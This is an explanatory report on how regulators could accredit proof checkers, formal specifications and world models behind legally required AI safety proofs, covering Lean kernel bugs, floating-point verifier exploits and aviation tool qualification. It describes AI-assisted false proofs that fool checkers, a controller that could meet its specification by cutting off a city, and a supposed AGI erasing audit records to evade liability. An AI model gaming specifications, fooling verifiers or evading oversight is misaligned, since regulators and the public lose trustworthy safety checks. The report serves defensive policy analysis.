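# Accrediting the proof checkers, formal specifications and world models behind a legally required AI safety proof

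## What a mandated safety proof rests on

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program or chip behaves as intended, rather than only testing it. They state the behaviour they want in a formal language, then construct a proof that the design has it. A separate program, the proof checker, goes through the proof step by step and accepts or rejects it. Chip designers have relied on automatic provers since about 2000, and researchers have, with enormous effort, verified larger systems such as seL4, the innermost layer of an operating system.

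Since 2023 a group of AI researchers has argued for extending the method to advanced AI. Some of them want a law that would let an AI system run only with a machine-checked proof that it meets a stated safety specification. This report calls such a rule a proof requirement. As of December 2026 no jurisdiction has one. A safety proof rests on the assumptions that the checker works, that the formal specification expresses what the law meant, and that the world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings) resembles the actual world. Somebody has to approve the checker, the specification and the model, and the founding proposals address only briefly who that should be.

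### The proposals

The strictest version is in *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who heads a small organisation called Beneficial AI Research. The paper builds on proof-carrying code, an idea in George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that running it will respect certain rules, so the person who runs it need not trust the person who wrote it. Early uses proved modest properties, such as never confusing one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to prove far more ambitious properties and have hardware check the proofs. Their proposed graphics processors could not run a program without a valid proof. Drones and DNA synthesisers would have similar checks, called "provable contracts", and "meta-contracts" would control changes to the rules.

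AI may discover the algorithm, write the code and find the proof. Humans remain responsible for the specification, with AI assistance, and AI is not allowed to write the checker. The scheme depends on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. One checker for the proof language Metamath takes 300 lines of Python. Finding proofs is also getting easier. In *Provably Safe AI*, a November 2025 talk, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems working from a human-written specification produced both code and proof in 82% of attempts in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. As that work gets easier, more of the remaining risk comes from the parts that humans supply.

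Tegmark and Omohundro compare their legal proposal to drug regulation. A drug company must satisfy experts at the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a drug. Similarly, an AI developer would have to prove compliance with safety standards, and the law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to block code that lacks a proof. The comparison is loose, because the agency's experts weigh the evidence for each drug, whereas an automatic check involves no human judgement at deployment. People would have to exercise that judgement beforehand, in deciding on the specification, the model and the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro don't specify who would do this, saying only that the standards "would be agreed upon by society".

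*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave the idea its general form. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification that describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be weaker than a full proof, such as an estimate that converges on the true risk with more computation. The paper also ranks the options for each component. World models range from none at all, through trained black-box simulators and causal models fully audited by human experts, to models proven to soundly simplify the laws of physics. The specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation. Because the developer must write down every assumption, regulators can challenge those assumptions.

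In his 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro later used the idea to argue against the main legal alternative, which is to let victims sue. He reasons that liability deters only if someone can trace a harm to its source. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can think as well as a human) to break into computers, erase audit records and conceal its own origin, so he would rather block the harmful action beforehand. But he also describes signed histories for AI models, which cloud companies and robot makers could demand before running anything, and concedes that these would let courts assign liability. That concession weakens his case against lawsuits, leaving the more ordinary argument that preventing harm is better than compensating for it.

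Liability remains an option. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that Tegmark co-founded, circulated a model bill for strict liability, under which developers pay for harm without victims having to prove negligence inside a closed laboratory. Victims would still have to show whose system did the damage, and Omohundro expects that they won't be able to. He suggests that bodies like NIST, the US standards institute, should write provable contracts.

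### What the proof proves

A guarantee of this kind has a standard form:

*In world model M, system A satisfies specification S with probability at least 1 − e.*

Power grids are among the infrastructure that Dalrymple and colleagues hope to secure, and an invented grid serves as the example here. A national electricity grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when power stations feed in more than customers draw, and falls when they feed in less. A large departure from 50 Hz makes protective equipment disconnect stations and customers, and can end in a blackout. An AI controller, A, adjusts generators and batteries from second to second to keep supply and demand in balance. Its developer submits a proof that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz (S), with a failure probability (e) of at most 10⁻⁶ per hour, which allows about one failure in 114 years.

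M is the largest part, containing equations for how generators respond to commands, a statistical description of demand, failure rates for lines and stations, and sensor delays. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that a world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. M might therefore allow for the sudden loss of the two largest stations at once, even if the usual loss is much smaller.

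The checker confirms that, given the world model M, A meets the specification S within e. This theorem holds whatever happens to the real grid. If M treats station failures as independent and one storm knocks out five stations, the proof is still valid even though the power goes out. S can also be wrong without the checker detecting it. If S mentions only frequency, a controller could satisfy it by cutting off a city whenever supply ran short, since this would hold the grid at 50 Hz. A formal statement that does not match the intent of its authors or of the law is called a misformalisation.

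The proof also rests on the checker, mainly on its kernel, the small core that does the checking, and kernels have had bugs. The 300 lines of Python are short enough to read, but they run on an interpreter, an operating system and a processor that are too complex to check by reading. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be believable, including whatever ensures that the controller on the grid is the same A that appears in the proof.

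All this qualifies the claim that an AI, however intelligent, cannot do what is provably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro support the claim with Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in all models has a proof. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some violation, which a hostile AGI may find. That is a reason to want a proof, but it does not make a proof sufficient, because the theorem concerns a formal description of the machine and its setting.

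*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on the most general form of the worry, that a proof based on current physics may lose its relevance when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that known physics is accurate within certain domains, and that a specification can forbid the system to leave them. For a grid, physics is probably the easiest part to model; demand, weather and human maintenance crews are harder. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more broadly that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. This seems right as a defence of having a model, but it doesn't help a regulator decide how far to believe a particular one.

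### How doubt about the model swamps the number

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what such doubt does to a very small risk estimate. An expert report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, they point out, gives the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Write H for the harm and G for "the argument is sound". Probability theory then gives

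P(H) = P(H | G) · P(G) + P(H | not G) · P(not G).

Neither P(G) nor P(H | not G) can exceed 1, so

P(H) ≤ P(H | G) + P(not G).

The chance of harm is at most the chance of harm if the safety argument is sound, plus the chance that the argument is flawed. For the grid, the proof bounds the first term at 10⁻⁶. Suppose the regulator's engineers see a 1% chance that the world model is wrong and have no other doubts. The sum is 0.010001, so the regulator can be assured only that the chance of harm in any given hour is at most about 1%. That bound is ten thousand times weaker than the one on the certificate, and tightening the proof from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would leave it at about 1%.

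The bound is a worst case because it assumes that a wrong model means certain failure. If a wrong model had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing failure in a given hour, the hourly risk would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the proved figure. The 1% doubt does not accumulate from hour to hour, because the model is either adequate or not from the start. Over a full year the proved risk is about 0.9%, and including the doubt raises the bound to about 1.9%, a much smaller proportional increase than in the hourly bound.

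Ord and colleagues' analysis of biomedical retractions gives a rough check on the 1% figure. The raw retraction rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical estimate put it between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They treat this as a floor on the share of flawed papers, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Biomedicine is a poor stand-in for grid engineering, but these figures give no reason to think that one in a million would be a reasonable level of doubt.

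"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. A machine-checked proof is very effective against calculation errors but does little about errors in the theory or the model. The paper's scheme leaves out misformalisation because it treats the definition of the catastrophe as settled.

Models can also become outdated. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, so a system proved safe for n steps deserves confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand per hour, confidence in the guarantee falls to about 42% over a year of grid operation. They recommend watching for signs that the model has failed, keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over, and deploying for limited periods.

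Courts have faced such risk estimates before. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the Large Hadron Collider, where a physicist spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, and argues that such a figure is not robust when the chance that the estimate is wrong is far greater. Ord and colleagues see a second, independent argument as a partial remedy. Two grid models, each with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, would both be flawed only once in ten thousand cases, provided the teams behind them shared no data, textbooks or assumptions, which is a hard condition to meet.

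### The law as it stands

Current AI law requires much less than a proof. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) found that the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention neither quantify acceptable risk nor give a technical method for verifying it. *Position* (2026), which compares seven governance instruments, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the law California eventually passed omits the third-party safety determination in an earlier bill. Illinois now requires yearly audits, but these check whether AI companies keep their own published commitments (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

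The nearest existing rule is an annex to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* (2022), which requires two mathematical proofs that an online voting protocol, the abstract scheme of messages and encryption, meets the legal requirements. A symbolic proof assumes that the encryption is unbreakable and checks the exchange of messages for logical gaps. A cryptographic proof relies on stated assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard to solve.

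In the annex, the Swiss Federal Chancellery also specifies what the proofs may assume. The proof that a voter's ballot was recorded correctly must hold even if an attacker controls the voter's device, the servers and three of every four "control components", the separate machines that register votes, but it may assume that the fourth is honest. The attacker's chance of forging that proof may not exceed 0.1%. In the notation above, the law fixes S, e and much of M. Article 6 also lists what the soundness of the evidence given to voters and auditors depends on, including the auditors' own technical aids.

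The Swiss Federal Chancellery's official commentary, *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022), explains that the word "trustworthy" marks the elements that the protocol does not protect and that therefore need protection by other means. The precedent is limited because the proofs cover the protocol and not the running software, and the clause that requires them does not call for a machine to check them. A legislature can also stipulate which machine in a voting system counts as honest, but not how a country uses electricity in a heatwave.

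An ISO/IEC (2023) standard for verifying cryptographic protocols requires the evaluator to examine the proving tool, the model and the evidence separately. Regulators in other fields make similar distinctions, using terms that are easy to confuse. Tool qualification is the procedure by which a regulator accepts a software tool's output without checking it separately; on the grid, it would let the regulator rely on the proof checker's acceptance of a proof. Certification is a formal finding that a particular product, here the controller, meets the rules. Accreditation can mean official acceptance either of a component for a stated use, such as this world model for this grid, or of a body as competent to certify.

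Swiss electronic voting shows why these terms should be kept distinct. Under the rules before 2022, accredited outside bodies examined and certified most systems. In 2019, the publication of the source code and a subsequent independent evaluation exposed significant security flaws that the certifiers had missed. The Federal Chancellery now commissions most of the examinations itself.

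## How proof checkers work and how they have failed

A regulator could examine the checker more thoroughly than any other component behind a safety proof, because it is a finished program with a precise job. Even so, researchers in 2026 repeatedly got widely used checkers to accept false statements, usually with the help of AI. The best-documented cases come from Lean, a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs). Other proof assistants include Rocq (formerly called Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light.

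### From source text to verdict

Let p stand for "the grid's frequency stays above 49.5 Hz" and q for "it stays below 50.5 Hz". A very small theorem says that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. In Lean it looks like this:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The two lines after `by` are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. The first assumes p ∧ q and names that assumption h. The second takes the right half of h, then the left half, and pairs them.

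Lean doesn't check this text directly. In a stage called elaboration, a large program reads the notation, fills in whatever the author left out and runs the tactics. The result is a proof term, a complete proof in a small core language:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The core language treats a statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the theorem. Since h has type p ∧ q, its right half has type q and its left half has type p. The rule `And.intro` combines proofs of two statements into a proof of both, so the pair has type q ∧ p. The whole term is a function from proofs of p ∧ q to proofs of q ∧ p, which matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts it. If the author had forgotten to swap the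 halves, the pair would have had type p ∧ q and the kernel would have rejected the term.

Sometimes the kernel also has to calculate. Lean's proof of 1 + 1 = 2 can be the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. The kernel accepts it after reducing 1 + 1 and 2 to the same number. This test, called definitional equality, is much more complicated than the matching in the first example, and one of the August 2026 bugs involved it.

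The tactics, the elaborator and any AI that wrote the proof can be wrong without doing harm, because the kernel still has to check the term they produce. Lean's reference manual cites this check to explain why a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness. A regulator could then ignore how the developer found the proof and concentrate on the kernel, which is a much smaller program.

The kernel's size depends on the logic. Lawrence Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) argues that Lean and Rocq put too much into theirs. Both kernels contain rules for data types built step by step, such as lists. Rocq's also handles recursive functions with pattern matching, which Paulson links to several of its past bugs. Isabelle, which Paulson created, and the HOL family derive these features outside the kernel from a few axioms, so a mistake in the derivation cannot introduce a contradiction.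 They also follow Robin Milner's half-century-old design, in which the programming language prevents any code from creating a theorem except through the kernel's rules of inference. Such systems don't need to store proof terms, which Paulson regards as needless overhead.

Paulson advises anyone who cares mainly about soundness to use HOL Light or HOL4. But with stored proofs, the developer can give the regulator a file to check on a different computer with a different program, which matters more for a proof requirement than it does to a mathematician.

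### What else has to work

The kernel is only part of the trusted base. Lean's manual and the documentation of its checking tools also point to these assumptions:

- The logic is consistent, and any axioms that the proof adds are true.
- The formal statement means what it appears to mean. Elaboration translates the statement as well as the proof, so custom notation can make the statement that the kernel checks differ from the one a reader sees.
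- The compiler translated the kernel correctly. The runtime system, which manages the kernel's memory, and the library for very large whole numbers also work.
- The operating system and processor work, and so does any sandbox that isolates the submitted files.

In April, verification researcher Kiran Gopinathan showed how a proof can hold while the software beneath it fails. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Gopinathan, with Claude's help, ran generated inputs through a version of the zlib compression software that had a correctness proof in Lean. Across 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the verified application code. They did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of which was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in Lean's runtime. Lean's official kernel depends on the same runtime.

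### The bugs of 2026

People looking for soundness bugs usually try to get a checker to accept a proof of False, a statement that by definition has no proof. Every other statement follows from False, so a checker that accepts a proof of it can be made to accept anything, including a claim that a dangerous grid controller is safe.

For many years people found very few such bugs in Lean. In his post *Riemann con leche*, Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026) explains that this changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. A short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's official kernel, in other proof assistants and in the independent checkers for Lean proofs, which include nanoda (written in Rust) and lean4lean (written in Lean itself).

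On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that let hostile code produce a proof of any statement, but only if the code was already running in the same process as the kernel. Such code had more direct ways to cheat. Lean's release notes credit Patrick Hulin, working with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the bug.

Three days later Ramana Kumar, a developer of the verified checker Candle, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody has found an exception. Kumar's proof passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda.

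Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two checkers failed for unrelated reasons. The official kernel left out a check on one part of a data-type definition. Nanoda made that check but left out a different one, and the false proof exploited both gaps. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. On 28 July Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, and the Lean team had a fix ready within an hour. Lean4lean had the same bug because its author had ported that part of the code from the official kernel. On 20 August the flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as *CVE-2026-72844* (Lutra Security, 2026).

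More faults followed within weeks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to attack Lean's kernel, and the notes for Lean's 21 August release describe three new ways to prove False. The table lists the main Lean faults from July to September.

| Fix released | Fault, in general terms | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel left out a check, which only hostile code in its own process could exploit | Checking the exported proof in a separate process |
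| 28 July | The kernel left out a check on part of a data-type definition | A current copy of nanoda, though not a week-old one |
| 21 August | Answers to earlier equality tests could change the answers to later ones | Nanoda |
| 21 August | A test answered "no" to malformed input that it should have rejected | Probably lean4lean; nanoda also accepted the false proof |
| 21 August | A memory counter could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Any kernel that does not use Lean's runtime |
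| 21 August | Old versions of GMP, a library for large whole numbers, miscalculated in rare cases | Any kernel that does not use GMP |
| 14 September | A text function behaved differently when compiled than its logical definition says | Reading the list of axioms behind the proof |

The last row comes from the security firm Trail of Bits. Lean lets a proof author run a long calculation in compiled code and trust the result, which is faster than having the kernel calculate. For one function that extracts part of a text, the compiled code returned the whole text where the logical definition returned nothing. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed the blue tick marks it puts beside a finished proof. The kernel was not at fault. Whenever a proof relies on compiled code,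 Lean records an extra axiom, and a reader who asked for the list of axioms would have seen it. A regulator could refuse proofs that rely on compiled code, though checking would be slower.

According to Lean's September release notes, the three August routes to False all require a deliberately constructed input, and they matter for proofs from an untrusted source rather than for people checking their own work. That is reassuring for mathematics but much less so for a proof requirement, under which a company with money at stake would submit a proof that an AI probably wrote. The current edition of Lean's manual distinguishes "honest" from "malicious" proofs and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

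Breitner reports no case of an AI agent trying to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, only publicity stunts designed to look like one. However, those agents were mostly proving theorems whose truth had no consequences for them or their makers.

### Second opinions

The traditional defence is to recheck each proof with a kernel that somebody else wrote. Paulson was sceptical, writing on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem reported several further mistakes in the official kernel, all of which nanoda caught. Nanoda also rejects the August proofs that exploit the equality test. AI-assisted searches had found all these bugs first, but a regulator who ran both the official kernel and nanoda would have rejected the proofs that exploited them. The Collatz proof and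 the malformed-input bug show the limits of relying on one extra checker.

Lean's developers now encourage people to write more proof checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs many checkers on the same collection of good and bad proofs, and by December Breitner counted 36 entries. In Lean's published results, the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all reject the bad file in the test derived from the Collatz bug, but two lesser-known checkers, rpylean and nyaya, still accept a proof of False in the test for the equality bug. The 36 checkers are not all independent. Several have names such as "still-nanoda" and "sokonanoda", which suggest a common ancestor, and the case of lean4lean had already shown that bugs can spread through copied code. A later section covers how much such shared errors weaken a second check.

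Submitted files can also tamper with the checking process or prove something other than what the regulator asked, and an extra kernel does not catch either problem. Lean has a tool for both called Comparator, built for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. A regulator using it would write a "challenge" file containing the safety theorem without a proof, and the developer would submit a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results to a simple format. It then confirms that every definition used in the theorem is identical in the two files and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones. Finally, it runs the exported proof through the official kernel and, optionally, through nanoda.

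According to Lean's documentation, *Comparator* still depends on a secure sandbox, a working operating system and hardware, and at least one correct proof-checking kernel. The sandbox has a known weakness that users must work around until version 7.1 of Linux. Comparator also failed to catch the July bug involved in the Collatz proof, according to Lean's notes on the 28 July fix.

The regulator must also control everything that the challenge file imports, which for the grid means the world model M and the specification S. The controller A is harder to handle because the developer supplies it. Comparator allows a challenge to leave a definition blank for the developer to fill in, but its documentation warns that people can game many such challenges and requires an additional check of the definition supplied.

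People do not always take these precautions. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, explains which tests make AI-written Lean code trustworthy and notes that, by mid-November, nobody had run them systematically on that collection. A proof requirement would therefore have to prescribe the checking procedure as well as the checker.

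### Verified checkers and Gödel's theorem

A more ambitious defence is to prove the checker itself correct. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) began this work for Lean, and the attempt exposed one soundness bug before the paper appeared. The proof did not yet cover the data-type rules behind the July 2026 bug. De Moura says that finishing that part would have revealed the July bug.

Breitner tried a different approach that summer, starting on 30 July with a checker that would justify each of its steps in a second, simpler logic. Nobody would have to trust this checker, because each run would produce its own evidence. It checked a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Breitner then turned to con-leche, a checker with a single proof covering all its runs.

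That proof translates Lean's logic into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each object of the type becomes a member of the set. False becomes the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

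Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to have the same bug. Since October, one Lean command has been able to recheck a project with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron. De Moura warns that the current method of external checking does not scale to the largest projects. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and one recent project has over 50 million. A proof about an advanced AI system could plausibly be even larger.

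This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. If that proof relied on a kernel bug, it would not establish con-leche's correctness. Such an accident is unlikely, since the known bugs needed contrived inputs, but the author was an AI, and Lean's manual says to treat that case with suspicion. Checking the same proof with unrelated kernels reduces the risk.

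Candle is a verified counterpart of HOL Light, and Paulson calls it the ultimate choice for soundness. Its developers used another system, HOL4, to prove it correct down to its machine code. MetaRocq's approach is closer to con-leche's. It uses Rocq to verify a checker for a large part of Rocq's own logic.

Verifying a checker in its own logic runs into Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. (Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the completeness theorem, a different result.) The second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose that con-leche accepts every valid Lean proof. A proof in Lean that con-leche never accepts False would then show that Lean's logic is consistent, which is what Gödel rules out. The actual theorem avoids this by having a condition:

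*If the set theory used as a model is consistent, con-leche never accepts a proof of False.*

MetaRocq's developers similarly assume as an axiom that every calculation in Rocq's logic ends, and consistency follows from that axiom.

Verifying a checker always requires some mathematical assumption, and a regulator who accepts the checker also accepts that assumption. Mathematicians know quite precisely what the assumption is for Lean. Earlier results showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory remains consistent after the addition of infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite set. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) builds on those results to prove that the two systems agree on every statement of second-order arithmetic, meaning statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Any claim about the behaviour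 of a finite digital controller can take that form. Logicians have studied this kind of set theory for decades without finding a contradiction, a much better record than any kernel's.

Gödel's theorem also does not stop anyone from proving that a program correctly follows the rules of a logic, and the Lean faults of 2026 were failures to follow those rules. An unconditional proof of self-consistency would not be worth having anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency.

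Lean's developers are simplifying the rules that a kernel has to implement. Until recently, Lean's equality test was not transitive. The kernel could accept that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to find that a equals c. The August equality bug arose from this. On 3 December, theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on Mastodon, wrote that they thought the latest test build of Lean has a transitive equality test.

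### Neural networks and rounding

A sound checker can still approve a proof that assumes the wrong kind of arithmetic. Suppose the grid controller contains a neural network that must never order more than 100 megawatts from a battery. A neural network verifier takes the network and a range of inputs, and tries to prove that the output stays within the limit for all of them. Many verifiers model the network as using exact real numbers, but a computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds the result of each operation.

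Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In exact arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ equals 1. In the common double-precision format, a computer that adds first gets 0, because it rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 down to 10¹⁶. A computer that subtracts 10¹⁶ from itself before adding 1 gets 1. Neural networks add up long lists of numbers, and different chips and software libraries may add them in different orders.

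Kai Jia and Martin Rinard demonstrated the consequences in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). They tested a verifier that claimed to settle every case exactly, and found images on which its guarantee about a trained image classifier was false. They also designed a network that led a second kind of verifier, which calculates cautious bounds, to a wrong conclusion.

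Interval arithmetic, the obvious repair, accounts for the verifier's rounding errors but not the deployed network's. The verifier replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and always rounds outwards, so the result of exact arithmetic is certain to lie between the bounds. But the deployed network also rounds, and its result can fall outside them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed this in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) by building networks that behave differently depending on the precision and order of the operations on the machine running them. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that a guarantee for the deployed calculation is much harder to compute.

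Proof assistants are beginning to supply some of what such a guarantee needs. Lean gained logical models of its two floating-point formats in August 2026, so a proof can refer to the rounded numbers. In November, Alonso (2026) listed a new Isabelle development on verifying neural networks with intervals in *Weekly reads*. A developer can also leave a margin. If rounding can change the network's output by at most 0.5 megawatts, a proof that the exact version never exceeds 99.5 is enough to show that the deployed version stays within 100. The developer must also prove the 0.5 megawatt bound, which holds only for particular chips, number formats and orders of calculation. The certificate would therefore have to name them, and moving the controller to a new processor could require a new proof.

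## How aviation qualifies software tools

Aircraft makers also depend on programs whose output nobody checks, and aviation authorities have a procedure for accepting them. The main guideline for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued jointly in December 2011. Its companion documents include DO-330 on tool qualification and DO-333 on formal methods. None of these documents is law. Under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), following them is one acceptable way to show that software complies with the law. An applicant may use another way if it is equally safe and EASA approves it.

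### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software* (Pothon and Ochem, 2025), a guide from a company that sells such tools, explains that qualifying the tool then replaces checking everything it produces. The goal is to have at least as much confidence in the tool as in the process it replaces, according to *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015).

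Many tools do not need qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a compiler usually needs none because engineers test the compiled program. Similarly, an AI that writes safety proofs would not need qualification, because the proof checker verifies its output. The checker would need qualification, because the regulator would rely on its result without repeating the check.

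How demanding the qualification is depends partly on the software level, which reflects the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft. Cofer's slides gloss level A as "everyone dies" and level D as "annoyance to crew". It also depends on what a faulty tool could do, for which DO-178C has three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so a faulty tool could insert an error. The usual example is a program that generates code from diagrams.
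- **Criterion 2:** the tool checks something and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing a different check, or a development step that could affect the software.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool checks something and could miss an error, and the applicant uses its result only for that check.

The criterion and the software level together give a Tool Qualification Level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

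| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14, and most tools are TQL-5.

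Criterion 2 was new in DO-178C, and the official explanation baffled some specialists, including Cofer, who questions it on a slide. Frédéric Pothon, who co-chaired the subgroup on tool qualification, explains it more clearly in *DO-330/ED-215* (2013). DO-178C relies on several successive filters, so that one may catch an error that another missed. An applicant who uses one tool's result to skip another check removes a filter and so needs more confidence in the tool. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards*, a set of slides on the same rules, illustrates the criterion with a formal proof that code conforms to its detailed requirements.

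### A qualification from start to finish

To qualify a proof checker by this procedure, a company starts with the plan for software aspects of certification, where it tells the authority how it will show that its software is acceptable. In the plan, the company names the checker, proposes a qualification level and explains which required activities the checker will replace.

Next it writes the tool operational requirements, which describe what the tool must do for this project. A proof checker, for example, might have to accept only valid proofs in a particular logic, reject malformed files and list every axiom a proof uses. The requirements would also cover the operating system and processor the checker will run on.

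The checker's developers may also have to supply evidence. At TQL-5 they don't have to supply any, and the company can treat the checker as a black box. At TQL-4 they must describe all of the checker's functions, including those the company doesn't need, give some detail of its architecture, and verify that it works as described. At TQL-1 the work is about as demanding as developing level A flight software.

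The company then installs the checker on the computers where it will run and tests it against the operational requirements. It must also validate those requirements by checking that they are complete enough to justify its plan to skip certain activities. A checker could pass every test of its ability to reject bad proofs and still fail validation if no requirement called for a list of axioms.

At every level, somebody must also go through the tool's known problems and decide whether any of them matters for this use. This is difficult without information from the vendor, as Pothon admits, but it is one of the more useful steps for a proof checker. Anyone who looked at nanoda's recent fixes in July 2026 would have found one of the two holes that the false Collatz proof exploited.

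Finally, the applicant submits its plans and a summary of the results to the authority, which can ask to see the rest. EASA leaves the planned work and the evidence to the applicant. The authority decides whether the tool may replace the activities in question, as part of deciding whether to approve the aircraft or equipment. (In the United States it delegates many such findings to manufacturers' own employees, including Boeing's, a practice that a later section examines.)

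### Why approval covers one project

No aviation authority keeps a list of tools approved for general use. Pothon and Ochem say that a vendor's product should be called "qualifiable" until an authority has accepted it for a particular purpose on a particular project. A tool that suits one project may not suit another with different processes, requirements or hardware. They add that the amount of justification needed can vary with the auditor's background.

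Proof checkers show why the limit makes sense. The same Lean kernel might be acceptable for a grid controller whose proof uses only the standard axioms, but not for one whose proof relies on compiled code, because the compiled text function discovered in September 2026 could have made that proof worthless.

A company can reuse a tool's earlier qualification without new work only if the new use requires the same qualification level or a lower one, and the tool's version, qualification records, operational requirements and environment are unchanged. If only the workstation changes, the user can usually handle the change alone by analysing its effect and repeating the relevant tests. If the tool changes, the company must work out which parts to verify again. Vendors reduce the repeated work by selling packages of evidence that each customer completes for its own project.

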